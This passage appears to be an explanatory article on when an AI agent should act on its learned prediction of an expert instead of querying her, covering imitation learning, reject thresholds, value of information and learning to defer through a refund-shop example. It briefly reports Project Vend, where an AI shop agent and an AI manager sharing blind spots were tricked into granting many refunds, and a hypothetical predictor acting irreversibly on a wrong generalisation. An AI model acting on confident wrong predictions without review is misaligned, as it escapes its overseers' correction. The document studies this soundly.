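# When an agent should rely on a learned model of an expert instead of querying the expert

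## What does it mean to act on a model of an expert?

An agent that works for an expert can either ask the expert about a case and follow the answer, or predict the expert's decision from earlier decisions and act on the prediction. The agent may be a program that moderates comments or a language model that runs commands on a programmer's computer, and the expert may be a person or another AI system. Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying demonstrations, see prediction mainly as a way to save the expert's time. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, see the choice as a matter of oversight, because nobody looks at a case that the agent settles by prediction.

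Suppose an agent handles refund requests for an online shop, and a manager has the last word on all of them. For each request, the agent can ask her, or it can predict her decision and pay or refuse accordingly. One customer wants $40 back for a kettle with a cracked lid. Another wants $900 back for a camera he bought 45 days ago. The shop's limit is 30 days, but he says he spent the month in hospital. The agent has records of the manager approving refunds for about two hundred cracked, chipped or dented items, but no record of a hospital case.

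### Policies, models and queries

The manager's policy is how she decides what to do. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, in which a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For cracked kettles, the manager's policy might be "refund" with probability 0.98. The policy may be unwritten, and the manager may be unable to state it herself. An expert model is the agent's learned prediction of what she would do in a given situation, and acting on the model means carrying out the predicted decision without asking her.

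Acting on a model of an expert differs from relying on one's own skill, as the agent does in the problem that Danesh and colleagues set. Their agent has no model of the expert. It has its own policy, which is good enough for the tasks it trained on, and it chooses between using that policy and handing over control. A refund agent with its own idea of a fair refund might judge refunds better than the manager does but still predict her decisions poorly.

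An agent that queries the expert asks them to decide the present case. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent chooses at every step both an action and whether to query, and it observes the expert's action only if it queries. So if the agent refunds the kettle on its own prediction, it doesn't find out whether the manager would have agreed unless someone complains. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every action an agent takes on its own contains an implicit decision not to ask, so the agent makes this choice even if nobody designed it to.

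### How predictions go wrong

Expert models already exist for decisions similar to refunds. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one for the permissions people give AI assistants, such as whether a tax tool may see a Social Security number. They had about 200 people make such decisions. A language model then predicted each person's further decisions from their past ones, what they had reported about privacy and AI, and the choices of similar people. It predicted 85.1% correctly. With a stricter confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but only 25.9% of the requests met it, and people would have had to decide the rest themselves.

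Both figures probably make the method look better than it is. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or they could answer yes or no and ask to be prompted again next time. The researchers scored the model only on the "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up less than half of the total.

The uncertainty about the camera request is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data about the expert. A few queries about customers who were in hospital would remove most of it. In the permission study, the model's accuracy was 66.9% with none of a person's past decisions, 77.7% with decisions from one to four scenarios, and 85.1% with the full history of four to sixteen.

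Expert variability is how much an expert's choices differ in the same situation, and more queries do not remove it. Suppose the manager approves about seven in ten requests that miss the deadline by one day, depending on how busy she is. A hundred more queries would give the refund agent a better estimate of that rate, but the agent still could not be sure what she will decide tomorrow. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows for such experts by treating each answer as a random draw from the expert's policy.

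It can be hard to tell from outside which kind of uncertainty is present. For one participant in the permission study, whose choices varied a great deal, the predictions were right only 49.0% of the time. This person followed an orderly policy that could easily be mistaken for erratic behaviour: they were generally willing to share data in the smart-home, travel and health domains, and tended to refuse in social, finance and shopping. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen more of one group of domains and applied its pattern to the other. If they are right, more examples from the underrepresented domains would have helped, so the uncertainty was mostly epistemic.

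Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent now meets. If the shop starts to sell concert tickets, two hundred cases of cracked kettles are poor evidence of what the manager will do when a singer cancels. In principle, the agent can at least notice that tickets are new.

A gap in its hypotheses is harder to notice. Realizability is the assumption that the expert's true policy is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the refund agent's hypotheses all use only the price, the age of the purchase and the damage, but the manager also considers how often the customer has returned things. Then no hypothesis describes her correctly, which is called misspecification. More data may not help, because the agent can become very confident in the least inaccurate of its wrong hypotheses.

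This matters because an agent's confidence does not always fall when its accuracy does. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so the manager would agree with 90% of the refund predictions it makes with 90% confidence. An agent can be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated on particular kinds of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred several language models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models handed decisions back to a person. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the self-estimate averaged 80% and the true accuracy 78%, but the estimate was 38 percentage points too low in one set of loan applications and 27 points too high in one set of online comments. A refund agent with errors like these would ask the manager about kettles when it didn't need to, and refund late cameras without asking her when it should have.

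A confident error is a wrong prediction made with enough confidence that the agent doesn't query the expert. For example, the photograph of the cracked lid may have been submitted with three earlier claims. The manager would have recognised it, but the agent predicts with 98% confidence that the manager would approve a refund, and pays. In the permission study, roughly one in eighteen confident predictions was wrong. A rule that sends only doubtful cases to the expert cannot catch these errors.

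### Actions, approval and goals

So far the agent has modelled what the manager does, but it could model something else about her. In an essay on Arbital, a site that collects writing on AI alignment, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes three kinds of learner. Imitation learners take the action the user would tell them to take, approval-directed agents take the action she would most approve of, and narrow value learners take the action she would prefer, given her short-term aims.

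An agent can model what an expert would say, what she would approve, or what her goals are. For many refund requests, all three models lead to the same action, but sometimes they differ. Suppose a customer complains about a scratched lamp, and the manager would order a refund if asked. An agent that models her answers would give the refund. An agent that models her approval might offer a replacement from a batch that has sat unsold for a year, which she would never have thought of but would approve at once. An agent that models her goals, such as keeping good customers and avoiding losses, might work out that this customer has cost the shop $600 since January and refuse both the refund and the replacement.

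The three also fail differently. A comment on *What is narrow value learning?* describes a person who does each of two things half the time, and an agent that can predict the details of only one. Suppose the manager settles half of the complaints with a plain refund and half with a compromise whose careful wording the agent can't predict. An agent that copies her actions will issue refunds half the time and garbled compromises the other half. An agent that infers her goals can conclude that refunds are acceptable to her and always issue those.

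Approval also has a weakness, which Ryan Carey raised in reply to Christiano's essay. An agent that searches for the best option can land on one that nobody foresaw, whereas copying keeps the agent near things people do. For the refund agent, the settlement with the highest predicted approval may be one whose approval the model overestimates.

Modelling goals looks attractive because it promises better decisions than the expert's own. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, also by Christiano, describes the hope of splitting human decisions into a rational part and a part made of noise and error, then using better reasoning to pursue only the rational part. He thinks it "remains to be seen" whether this can work. He also doubts that one has to choose between policies and goals. An agent that aims at approval can infer the manager's goals to predict what she will approve, and can depart from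 those goals when it predicts that she would object to the result.

Christiano is optimistic about all three kinds of learner, because even a rough model of a person should be enough to predict that she does not want to be harmed or manipulated and would like the agent to ask her. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might instead form a neat generalisation, such as that people approve of whatever maximises some notion of utility, get that notion slightly wrong, and do something irreversible as a result. Christiano replied that this would plainly be a bad prediction, so the question is how hard it is for the agent to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. On this framing, the two still disagree about how likely confident errors are in the cases that matter most.

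### When the expert is wrong

Christiano concedes that agents of all three kinds have only as much foresight as the user. An expert model's accuracy measures how closely it agrees with the expert, not how well the expert decides, so a perfect copy of a manager repeats all her mistakes.

In the permission study, Wu and colleagues compared people's choices with a list of the data that each task needed. No participant made the appropriate choice every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least nine in ten types of data. Most of the inappropriate choices were oversharing, and a model that reproduces 85% of such decisions reproduces the oversharing too. Some of the refusals that the researchers counted as inappropriate may have been deliberate, as when someone would rather type in a passport number than let an agent fetch it.

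Asking does not help either if the expert has the same blind spots as the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a real case close to the refund example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let one AI agent run a small shop for its staff and made a second AI agent its manager. The shop agent had to ask the manager before treating customers leniently. The manager refused more than a hundred such requests and granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, so the queries had some effect, but refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many deficiencies, which is to be expected because both ran on the same underlying model. This was one shop, with customers who enjoyed tricking it, and the numbers would not carry over to a human manager, though the problem of shared blind spots might.

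An agent could try to judge whether its expert deserves trust. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, 2025) proposes ways for a learner to infer this when the expert may be ineffective or compromised. That learner can use the outcomes of its own actions as evidence, but a refund agent that sees only the manager's decisions has nothing to check them against.

### Why not always ask, or never?

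Even if the manager is the standard, an agent that asks her about everything saves her no work and makes every customer wait until she is free. Her answers also get worse, because people who must approve action after action stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic measured the effect on its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such requests and the testers were not working on their own projects. But a decline is what one would expect when people answer many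 prompts in a row. The same article reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. Still, a query about a kettle takes up not only a minute of the manager's time but also attention that the manager will need for the camera.

At the permission model's 85% accuracy, an agent that never asked the manager would decide about 150 of a shop's thousand weekly requests differently from how she would. It would also keep doing so, because it learns what she would have decided only when it asks.

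The agent therefore has to choose case by case. According to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the choice depends on the chance that the prediction is wrong, the cost of a wrong action and the cost of a query. The two costs determine the query threshold, the level of confidence below which the agent asks the expert. Confidence of 95% can be enough for the kettle, where a mistake costs $40, but too little for the camera, where a mistake costs $900. The cost of a mistake about the camera also depends on which mistake it is. If the shop wrongly refuses to pay a customer, it can still apologize and pay, but it rarely recovers money paid to a fraudster.

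*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which deals with junior AI agents that can pass a task up to a senior one, adds the senior agent's reliability to the calculation, since asking is less useful when the senior agent is often wrong. Whether reliability belongs there depends on what counts as a mistake. If the agent's job is to decide as the manager would, her answer is correct by definition and her reliability is irrelevant. But if its job is to make good decisions about refunds, asking a careless or exhausted manager is less useful, and sometimes not worth doing.

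## How does an agent learn a model of an expert from interaction?

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which the agent learns from examples of the expert's recorded decisions. For the refund agent, each example pairs a request (the item, the price, the age of the purchase, the customer's story) with what the manager did. A standard supervised learning algorithm looks for the policy whose decisions differ from hers least often on these examples. The manager doesn't have to be present while the agent learns.

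Cloning assumes that the situations in the records resemble those the agent will meet. This assumption is mostly safe for refunds, because the agent's decision on one request doesn't affect the next. An agent that gets one request in a thousand wrong this week will probably do about as well next week. The assumption fails when the agent's own decisions shape what comes next. Suppose the manager also lets the agent handle a dispute with a supplier over a faulty batch of kettles, and the dispute runs to a hundred messages. In message 12 the agent threatens to sue, which the manager never does, and the supplier's lawyer replies. The manager's records contain no lawyers' letters, so the agent's next message is close to a guess, and a bad guess takes the dispute even further from anything she has dealt with.

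### Why small errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the bound on a clone's extra loss, compared with the expert's, grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss of at most 1, and the clone picks a different action from the expert in an average fraction e of the situations the expert meets. The chance that the clone departs from the expert during the task is at most T × e. After that, it may face only situations its training didn't cover, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, for a loss of at most T. Its expected extra loss is therefore at most T × e × T, or T² × e.

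With T = 100 steps per run and e = 0.001, the clone makes a mistake in at most one run in ten. If all 100 steps in those runs count as bad, the clone averages up to 10 extra bad steps per run, even though it errs in only 0.1% of the situations the expert encounters.

Ten is an upper bound, which the clone would reach only if it made its mistakes at the very start and never recovered. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a less extreme case, in which a program predicts the next item in a sequence. In training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees only its own previous prediction. For the same T and e, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, which is about half the bound but still far more than the 0.1 expected if errors didn't carry over.

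The bound is much lower if the expert could repair the agent's mistakes. Suppose that if the expert took over after any wrong step, that step would add at most u to the total cost, including the cost of correcting it. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most u × T × e. In the proof, the expert first takes every step, then the agent takes the first step and the expert the rest, then the agent takes the first two, and so on. Each extra step given to the agent adds at most u, and only if the agent and the expert disagree at that step.

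For the same numbers and u = 1, the bound is 0.1, or one extra bad step in ten runs. For u = 10 it is 1, and for u = 100 it is back at 10. So the smaller bound depends on mistakes being recoverable. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, define a task as recoverable for a given expert if no single action can change the expected cost by more than a fixed amount when the expert acts from then on. The manager can probably repair the damage from a threatening message with a phone call, but she can't take back a signed settlement.

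The error rate e also covers different situations in the two bounds. In the linear bound, e is the error rate in the situations the agent itself reaches. An agent that errs once in a thousand times on the manager's records might err once in twenty times on lawyers' letters, and with u = 1 the linear bound would then be 5.

### Training on the agent's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce that error rate. It starts with a clone trained on the expert's records. The agent then does the task itself, and the expert labels each situation that came up with what she would have done. The agent adds these labels to the records and retrains on all of them. After several rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test. In the version described in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert only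 has to say whether she agrees with the agent's action and, if not, what it should have done instead. In the supplier dispute, the manager would read the lawyer's letter and write the reply she would have sent, which would give the next version of the agent at least one example of backing down.

In basic DAgger, the expert labels a message after the agent has sent it to the supplier, so the label can improve only later messages and is not quite a query. Ross and colleagues also allow the expert to control some steps in early rounds and fewer in later ones. If an agent queries the expert on the job and asks about the right situations, the answers can improve both its current message and later ones, since the questions come from situations it has reached itself.

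The original DAgger experiments show what cloning misses. In a kart-racing game, a simple controller learned to steer from a person's driving, with about a thousand data points per lap. More laps didn't help the clone, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of getting back from the edge of the track. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the controller no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against an obstacle, because its expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where only the previous letter carries over from one step to the next. It got 85.5% of characters right, compared with 83.6% for cloning.

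DAgger also guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies it has trained stays within about u × T × e of the expert's cost, plus a constant. Here e is the error rate of the best single policy in hindsight, over all the situations that came up. If no available policy can imitate the expert well, e stays high and the guarantee is weak. The proof also needs a convex loss function, and a plain count of mistakes isn't convex. Li and Zhang constructed a task in which any learner that picks one policy per round from a fixed set does almost as badly as possible in every round, even though some policy in the set would have had at most about half the loss on the same situations. Their remedy is to draw a new policy from the set at every step.

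In practice, the expert's time may be the bigger problem. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that the expert in DAgger was usually another algorithm, because the expert had to relabel every sample. In robotics, constant switching between the machine's actions and the expert's makes it hard for people to give good corrections, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026). The variant HG-DAgger lets the human expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control. She no longer has to relabel samples, but she does have to keep watching, and the refund manager wanted an agent to free her time for other work.

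The theory also assumes that the agent can restart the task as often as it likes. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, point out that much real work doesn't allow this. Their example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email and can't restart a relationship that has gone wrong.

### What else interaction is good for

Compounding errors were long the standard reason for preferring interaction to cloning. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that interaction also reduces how much the agent has to be able to represent. According to 2024 work cited in the paper, the apparent gap between interaction and cloning disappears when the agent can represent the expert's policy accurately.

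Suppose the manager resolves some complaints with a voucher and others with a discount code, for no important reason. An agent that copies her policy must learn when she picks each one. It could instead learn her value function, which gives the total expected reward from taking an action now and leaving every later decision to her. If vouchers and discount codes work equally well, the value function is the same for both.

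Viano and colleagues propose OVI, an algorithm that builds its policy one step of the task at a time. At each step, it runs the policy it has so far and asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. It then alternates between choosing, from a set of candidate value functions, the one that rates the expert's choices highest relative to the agent's, and shifting the agent's choices towards the actions that this function rates highly. If the true value function is among the candidates, and none of them rates the expert's choices much higher than the agent's, then the agent must be doing nearly as well as the expert.

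The main assumption is therefore realizability again, but for the expert's value function instead of her policy. The agent must also be able to query the expert along its own path, though it never needs to see a reward. Under these assumptions, the number of queries that suffices grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. If the maximum total reward stays fixed, doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of queries in the basic guarantee by about 32, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16. A more elaborate version reduces these factors to about 8 and 4.

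Demonstrations alone are not enough in general. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, where any method that learns only from demonstrations needs more of them as the number of possible situations grows. Knowing the reward function isn't enough either, even with queries, because it specifies which outcomes are good but not which actions lead to them.

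They also tried this on four small simulated control tasks. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the learners had between 2 and 64 neurons per layer. Cloning and DAgger did well at full size but got worse as the learners shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with 2 neurons per layer. These runs used a simplified OVI that the proof doesn't cover. The researchers leave open whether the method would help with language models and what happens if the true value function is missing from the candidates.

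In another simulated task, OVI quickly came to earn as much as the expert, but its behaviour remained as different from the expert's as before. That might satisfy a manager who cares only about results, but not one who wants the agent to decide as she would. OVI wouldn't give the agent a reliable prediction of what she would say.

### Copying actions or inferring goals

Inverse reinforcement learning models the expert's goals instead of her actions. It searches for a reward function that would explain her behaviour. Goals may still apply in situations that the records don't cover. If the refund agent has learned that the manager wants to keep loyal customers, it has some basis for deciding on refunds when a singer cancels a concert, even if the records include no cancelled concerts.

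Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), compared the two approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car started behind a simulated human driver and had to get past, ideally by making the driver give way. The robot had to predict the driver rather than obey an expert, but the learning problem is much the same. The theory-of-mind model assumed the driver pursued a weighted mix of aims, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding collisions, and learned only the weights. The black-box model was a neural network that predicted the driver's actions with no assumptions about aims. One version learned from recorded drives, as in cloning, and the other kept retraining on its own encounters with the driver, much as in DAgger. The researchers trained each of these models 30 times at every sample size and scored the robot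 in 25 test situations.

When the simulated driver matched the theory exactly, the theory-of-mind model did best. The retrained black-box model did almost as well but needed about a hundred times as much data. The black-box model that learned only from recordings never passed.

Choudhury and colleagues also built seven drivers who did not fit the theory, and the theory-of-mind model stayed ahead of the black box on four of them. For a driver with a different sense of how close was too close, the black box overtook it after 900 samples. For a driver who looked only one step ahead instead of five, the black box overtook it after 500 samples and ended up far better. The theory-of-mind model had stopped improving at about 250 samples because no choice of weights could describe someone so short-sighted. It also did much worse than the black box with a driver who panicked and stopped whenever a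 car came close behind.

The researchers then took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the seven altered drivers without retraining. The theory-of-mind model did better than the black box on all seven, including those where a retrained black box would have beaten it. It was therefore more robust to distribution shift, though the black box performed better with plentiful data.

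Some of that robustness arose because three of the altered drivers rarely had a chance to behave differently. Two differed only in how they treated their blind spots, where the robot hardly ever was, and the third reacted to lane changes that mostly didn't arise. The study covers one task with simulated people, and its sample counts can't be used to estimate how many decisions a refund agent would need. But the pattern is what statisticians would expect from any strong assumption, which helps when data are scarce but, if wrong, limits how good the model can get.

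### Keeping several hypotheses

A Bayesian learner keeps many candidate policies, whereas cloning and DAgger each end with one. It gives each candidate a weight, its estimate of the probability that the candidate is the expert's true policy. The weights before any observation are the prior. Each time the expert decides a case, the learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to her decision, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

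Suppose the refund agent considers three policies the manager might follow for late requests from customers who were in hospital, which are to approve 90%, 50% or 10% of them. The agent starts with equal weights on the three policies, so it predicts a 50% chance of approval. After the manager approves two requests, the weights are about 0.76, 0.23 and 0.01, and the predicted chance of approval is 80%. Then she refuses one. The weight on the 50% policy rises to 0.58, the weight on the 90% policy drops to 0.38, and the predicted chance of approval falls to 63%.

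The weights also help the agent tell epistemic uncertainty from expert variability. At the start, the agent predicted approval with probability 0.5 because its candidate policies gave different predictions. If it had already settled on the 50% policy, it would have made the same prediction, but only because the manager's decisions vary.

Cohen and colleagues use this method with a far larger set of candidates. In principle, the set can contain every program that computes a policy, with more prior weight on shorter programs. Their example is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients by four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client, a candidate policy sets the probability that the recommended restaurant has each feature at one third, two thirds or one, which makes 531,441 candidates. If the travel agent recommends a restaurant without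 a star to a client even once, that eliminates every candidate in which that client always gets a starred restaurant. Distinguishing a probability of one third from two thirds takes many more observations.

Their learner updates only on the expert's decisions, because if it also updated on its own, it would treat its guesses as evidence about the expert. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't need a task that restarts. It does need realizability, meaning that the expert's policy must have some weight at the start, because a policy with zero initial weight never gains any, whatever the expert decides.

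## When is a query worth its cost?

An agent should query the expert when the query costs less than the average cost of acting on its own prediction. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, w the cost of a wrong decision and q the cost of a query. Acting on the prediction costs (1 − p) × w on average, while querying costs q whatever the expert answers. A query is therefore worth its cost when q < (1 − p) × w, or equivalently when p < 1 − q/w.

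For the cracked kettle, suppose a query takes $2 worth of the manager's time and a wrong refund costs the shop $40. In units of $2, q = 1 and w = 20, so the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. At p = 0.9, acting would cost 2 on average, more than the query, so the agent should ask. At p = 0.97, acting would cost only 0.6, so the agent should go ahead. For the $900 camera, w is 450 and the threshold is about 0.998. If a mistake costs no more than a query, the threshold is zero or less and the agent never asks.

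This rule long predates language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise characters and can reject a character instead of naming it. He assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, and looked for the system with the lowest risk. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the optimum rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. The threshold is now called Chow's rule (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive it again for language-model agents, with the person's labour as the cost of a query, and prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost for a calibrated agent.

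In this form the rule treats all mistakes alike, although wrongly refusing to refund the camera might cost the shop only $50 and wrongly paying costs it $900. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) give the general rule in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*: the agent finds the action with the lowest expected cost and queries if that cost is higher than the cost of a query. If a query costs $2, the agent can refuse without asking when the chance that the manager would approve is below 4%, and can pay without asking only when that chance is above 99.8%.

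Often nobody can say what a query costs, because a manager's attention and a customer's goodwill aren't measured in the same units. Franc and colleagues show that the manager can instead set the share of cases she is willing to see, or the error rate she will accept among the cases the agent settles. With either target, the best strategy is for the agent to act when the expected cost of an error is below some threshold and ask when it is above. An error-rate target needs care because it limits only the average. If 900 of the week's requests involve kettles and each has a 0.1% chance of error, the agent can settle another hundred on which it is only 92% sure and still expect to be wrong less than 1% of the time overall.

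### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The agent doesn't know p, so it has to compare its own estimate with the threshold. If it overstates p by 0.04, its estimate reaches the 0.95 threshold when p is only 0.91. Acting at that point costs 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 on average, while a query costs 1. If it understates p by 0.04, it acts only when p is at least 0.99. Just below that point, it makes a query that costs 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.2. For kettles, the two biases are about equally bad, since each wastes at most 0.8 per request. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a constant bias, in either direction.

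When mistakes are expensive, as they are with cameras, it is much safer for an agent to understate p than to overstate it. An agent that understates p by 0.04 never estimates it above 0.96, so it asks about every camera, but it wastes at most the cost of one query each time. An agent that overstates p by 0.04 acts whenever p is at least 0.958, and at 0.958 the expected loss from acting is about 19 times the cost of a query.

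A designer who knows the bias can cancel it by moving the threshold, for example from 0.95 to 0.99 in the kettle case. Moving a single threshold doesn't work if the bias differs between kinds of case, as GPT-5-mini's did between loan applications and online comments. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed several thresholds related to the classes. A refund agent might likewise have one threshold for breakages and a stricter one for late returns.

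However, the agent only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on, so the estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

### When an answer settles more than one case

The one-decision rule leads to too few queries when the agent can learn from the answer. Suppose eleven customers bought kettles from the same batch, all report the same hairline crack, and the agent is 97% sure the manager would approve a refund. Taken one at a time, each request has an expected error cost of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than the cost of a query, so the agent refunds all eleven without asking. But the requests are identical, so the eleven predictions are right or wrong together. There is a 3% chance of eleven mistakes, which would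 cost 220, so the expected cost is 6.6. The agent should ask about the first kettle, because a single query costs 1 and would remove that expected cost.

For n identical cases, the threshold rises to 1 − q/(n × w), which is about 0.995 for eleven kettles. At p = 0.97, two identical cases are enough to justify a query.

This holds only if the 3% is epistemic uncertainty. If it is expert variability, the agent learns nothing about the tenth kettle from the manager's answer about the first, and the query is worth 0.6 again.

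The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the mistakes. If the manager spotted and corrected a wrong refund immediately, at no cost to herself, the agent would make the mistake only once. The expected cost would be 0.6, and acting first would be better. If each mistake had a 50% chance of being noticed, the agent would make about two before it was corrected, for an expected cost of 1.2, so it should ask. The two options break even at a detection rate of about 60%. In a shop, the rate depends on the kind of mistake, because customers wrongly refused a refund complain, but those wrongly given one generally keep quiet.

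Decision theorists have a general measure for this, the value of information, which goes back to work by Raiffa, Schlaifer and Howard in the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. The value of a question is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now, and the agent asks when this difference exceeds the cost of asking. If the question is what the manager would decide, and her decision counts as right, the difference is (1 − p) × w and Chow's threshold follows. The definition also covers other questions. Asking the manager whether she ever waives the deadline for illness might settle every hospital case. Asking the customer which hospital he was in has no value if the agent would do the same whatever he replied, even if the answer would reduce the agent's uncertainty about him.

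In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability and simulates answers to several candidate questions. It asks the question with the highest value after costs, and stops when no question is worth asking. They compared this method with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reaches a set confidence. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One test mixed an animal guessing game, worth 1 point for a right answer, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. When the cost per question was very low, the method scored 14.14 and the best fixed threshold scored 11.49. This gap is expected, because 1 − q/w differs between the two tasks, so no single threshold can suit both. The result is evidence against a fixed threshold, but not against one that the agent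 recalculates from the stakes of each case.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent can also learn by acting, if the user then corrects it. The paper's agent, REVOIR, compares the value of asking before acting with the value of acting first, after which the user might correct it. In a household-planning task without such corrections, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often calculated that asking a question would be no better than answering immediately.

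The users in these experiments were language models that read every answer, but the refund manager sees only what the agent brings to her, so a refund agent can't rely on her to correct its mistakes. Both methods also value an answer only for its use in the current task. If the agent asked about the first kettle, neither method would include how the answer helps with the other ten.

### When a mistake is extremely costly

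As w grows, the threshold 1 − q/w approaches 1. With q = 1, it is 0.95 for w = 20, 0.9995 for w = 2,000 and 0.9999995 for w = 2 million. If a mistake is too bad for any finite w to represent, the agent should query whenever there is any chance of making that mistake. Since a finite record of the manager's decisions almost never rules out every mistake, such an agent would keep querying forever.

Well before that point, the threshold becomes very hard to check. Being 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than once in 2,000 decisions requires about 6,000 decisions in a row without a mistake. The shop receives that many requests in six weeks, but it will never receive that many from people who were in hospital.

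If the agent's job is to make good decisions about refunds, the expert's mistakes matter too. If the manager is wrong with probability e, the expected loss from a query is q + e × w, and the threshold becomes 1 − e − q/w. If she is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold stays below 0.99 however large w is, because an agent that is right more than 99% of the time would do worse by handing the decision to her. Guarantees against catastrophe therefore need assumptions about the expert as well as a very large w.

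### Handing a case over or asking for information

So far the agent's predictions have been fixed, and the only choice was whether to use them. In learning to defer, designers use past cases with known correct answers to train a classifier together with a rule for handing cases over to an expert. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective, in which the system loses a point for each mistake it makes on the cases it keeps and, usually, for each mistake the expert makes on the rest. The designer can add a fixed penalty for each handover.

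Because the two parts learn together, the classifier can concentrate on the cases that the expert won't decide. The system can also learn where the expert is weak, which it couldn't do using only a threshold on its own confidence. However, the correct answers have to come from a source other than the expert. For refunds, that might be later evidence about which claims were fraudulent.

When an agent hands a case over to an expert, its own knowledge goes unused, which can be a serious loss. Suppose a customer returns a camera late and says he was in hospital. The right response depends on whether he has made false claims before, which only the agent can see, and on whether he was really in hospital, which only the manager can find out. Each of the four combinations calls for a different response: a full refund, store credit, a refund after inspecting the camera, or a refusal. If the combinations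 are equally common, the agent and the manager can each narrow the responses to two but then have to guess. Each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing which of them decides does any better. But if the agent asks the manager only whether the hospital story is true, and combines her answer with the customer's record, it is right every time.

Pugnana and colleagues use an example of this form to argue for learning to ask, which adds a second predictor that takes the expert's input as extra data. They prove that if the agent can ask about only a fixed share of cases, it should choose those where the expert's input would reduce its expected loss the most. These aren't always the cases where the agent is least confident. For example, if the hospital is abroad and never answers the phone, the manager can't find out more than the agent can, so asking her is a waste of time.

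The evidence from real data is weaker than the example. Pugnana and colleagues simulated an expert from the judgements of at least three physicians on each of about 4,400 chest X-rays. When the expert said only whether the patient was healthy, learning to ask did no better than learning to defer. When the system instead received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, accuracy improved by up to about 5%. The largest gain came when the system queried the expert on about 90% of the images, and the system beat both the expert alone and the machine alone only when it queried at least 95%. The comparison also favours asking, because the pooled views of several physicians contain more information than the single simulated verdict available to learning to defer.

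If an agent's only job is to decide as the manager would, asking her for a fact instead of a decision can't produce a better decision than hers, but it might still take less of her time.

### Several experts and long queues

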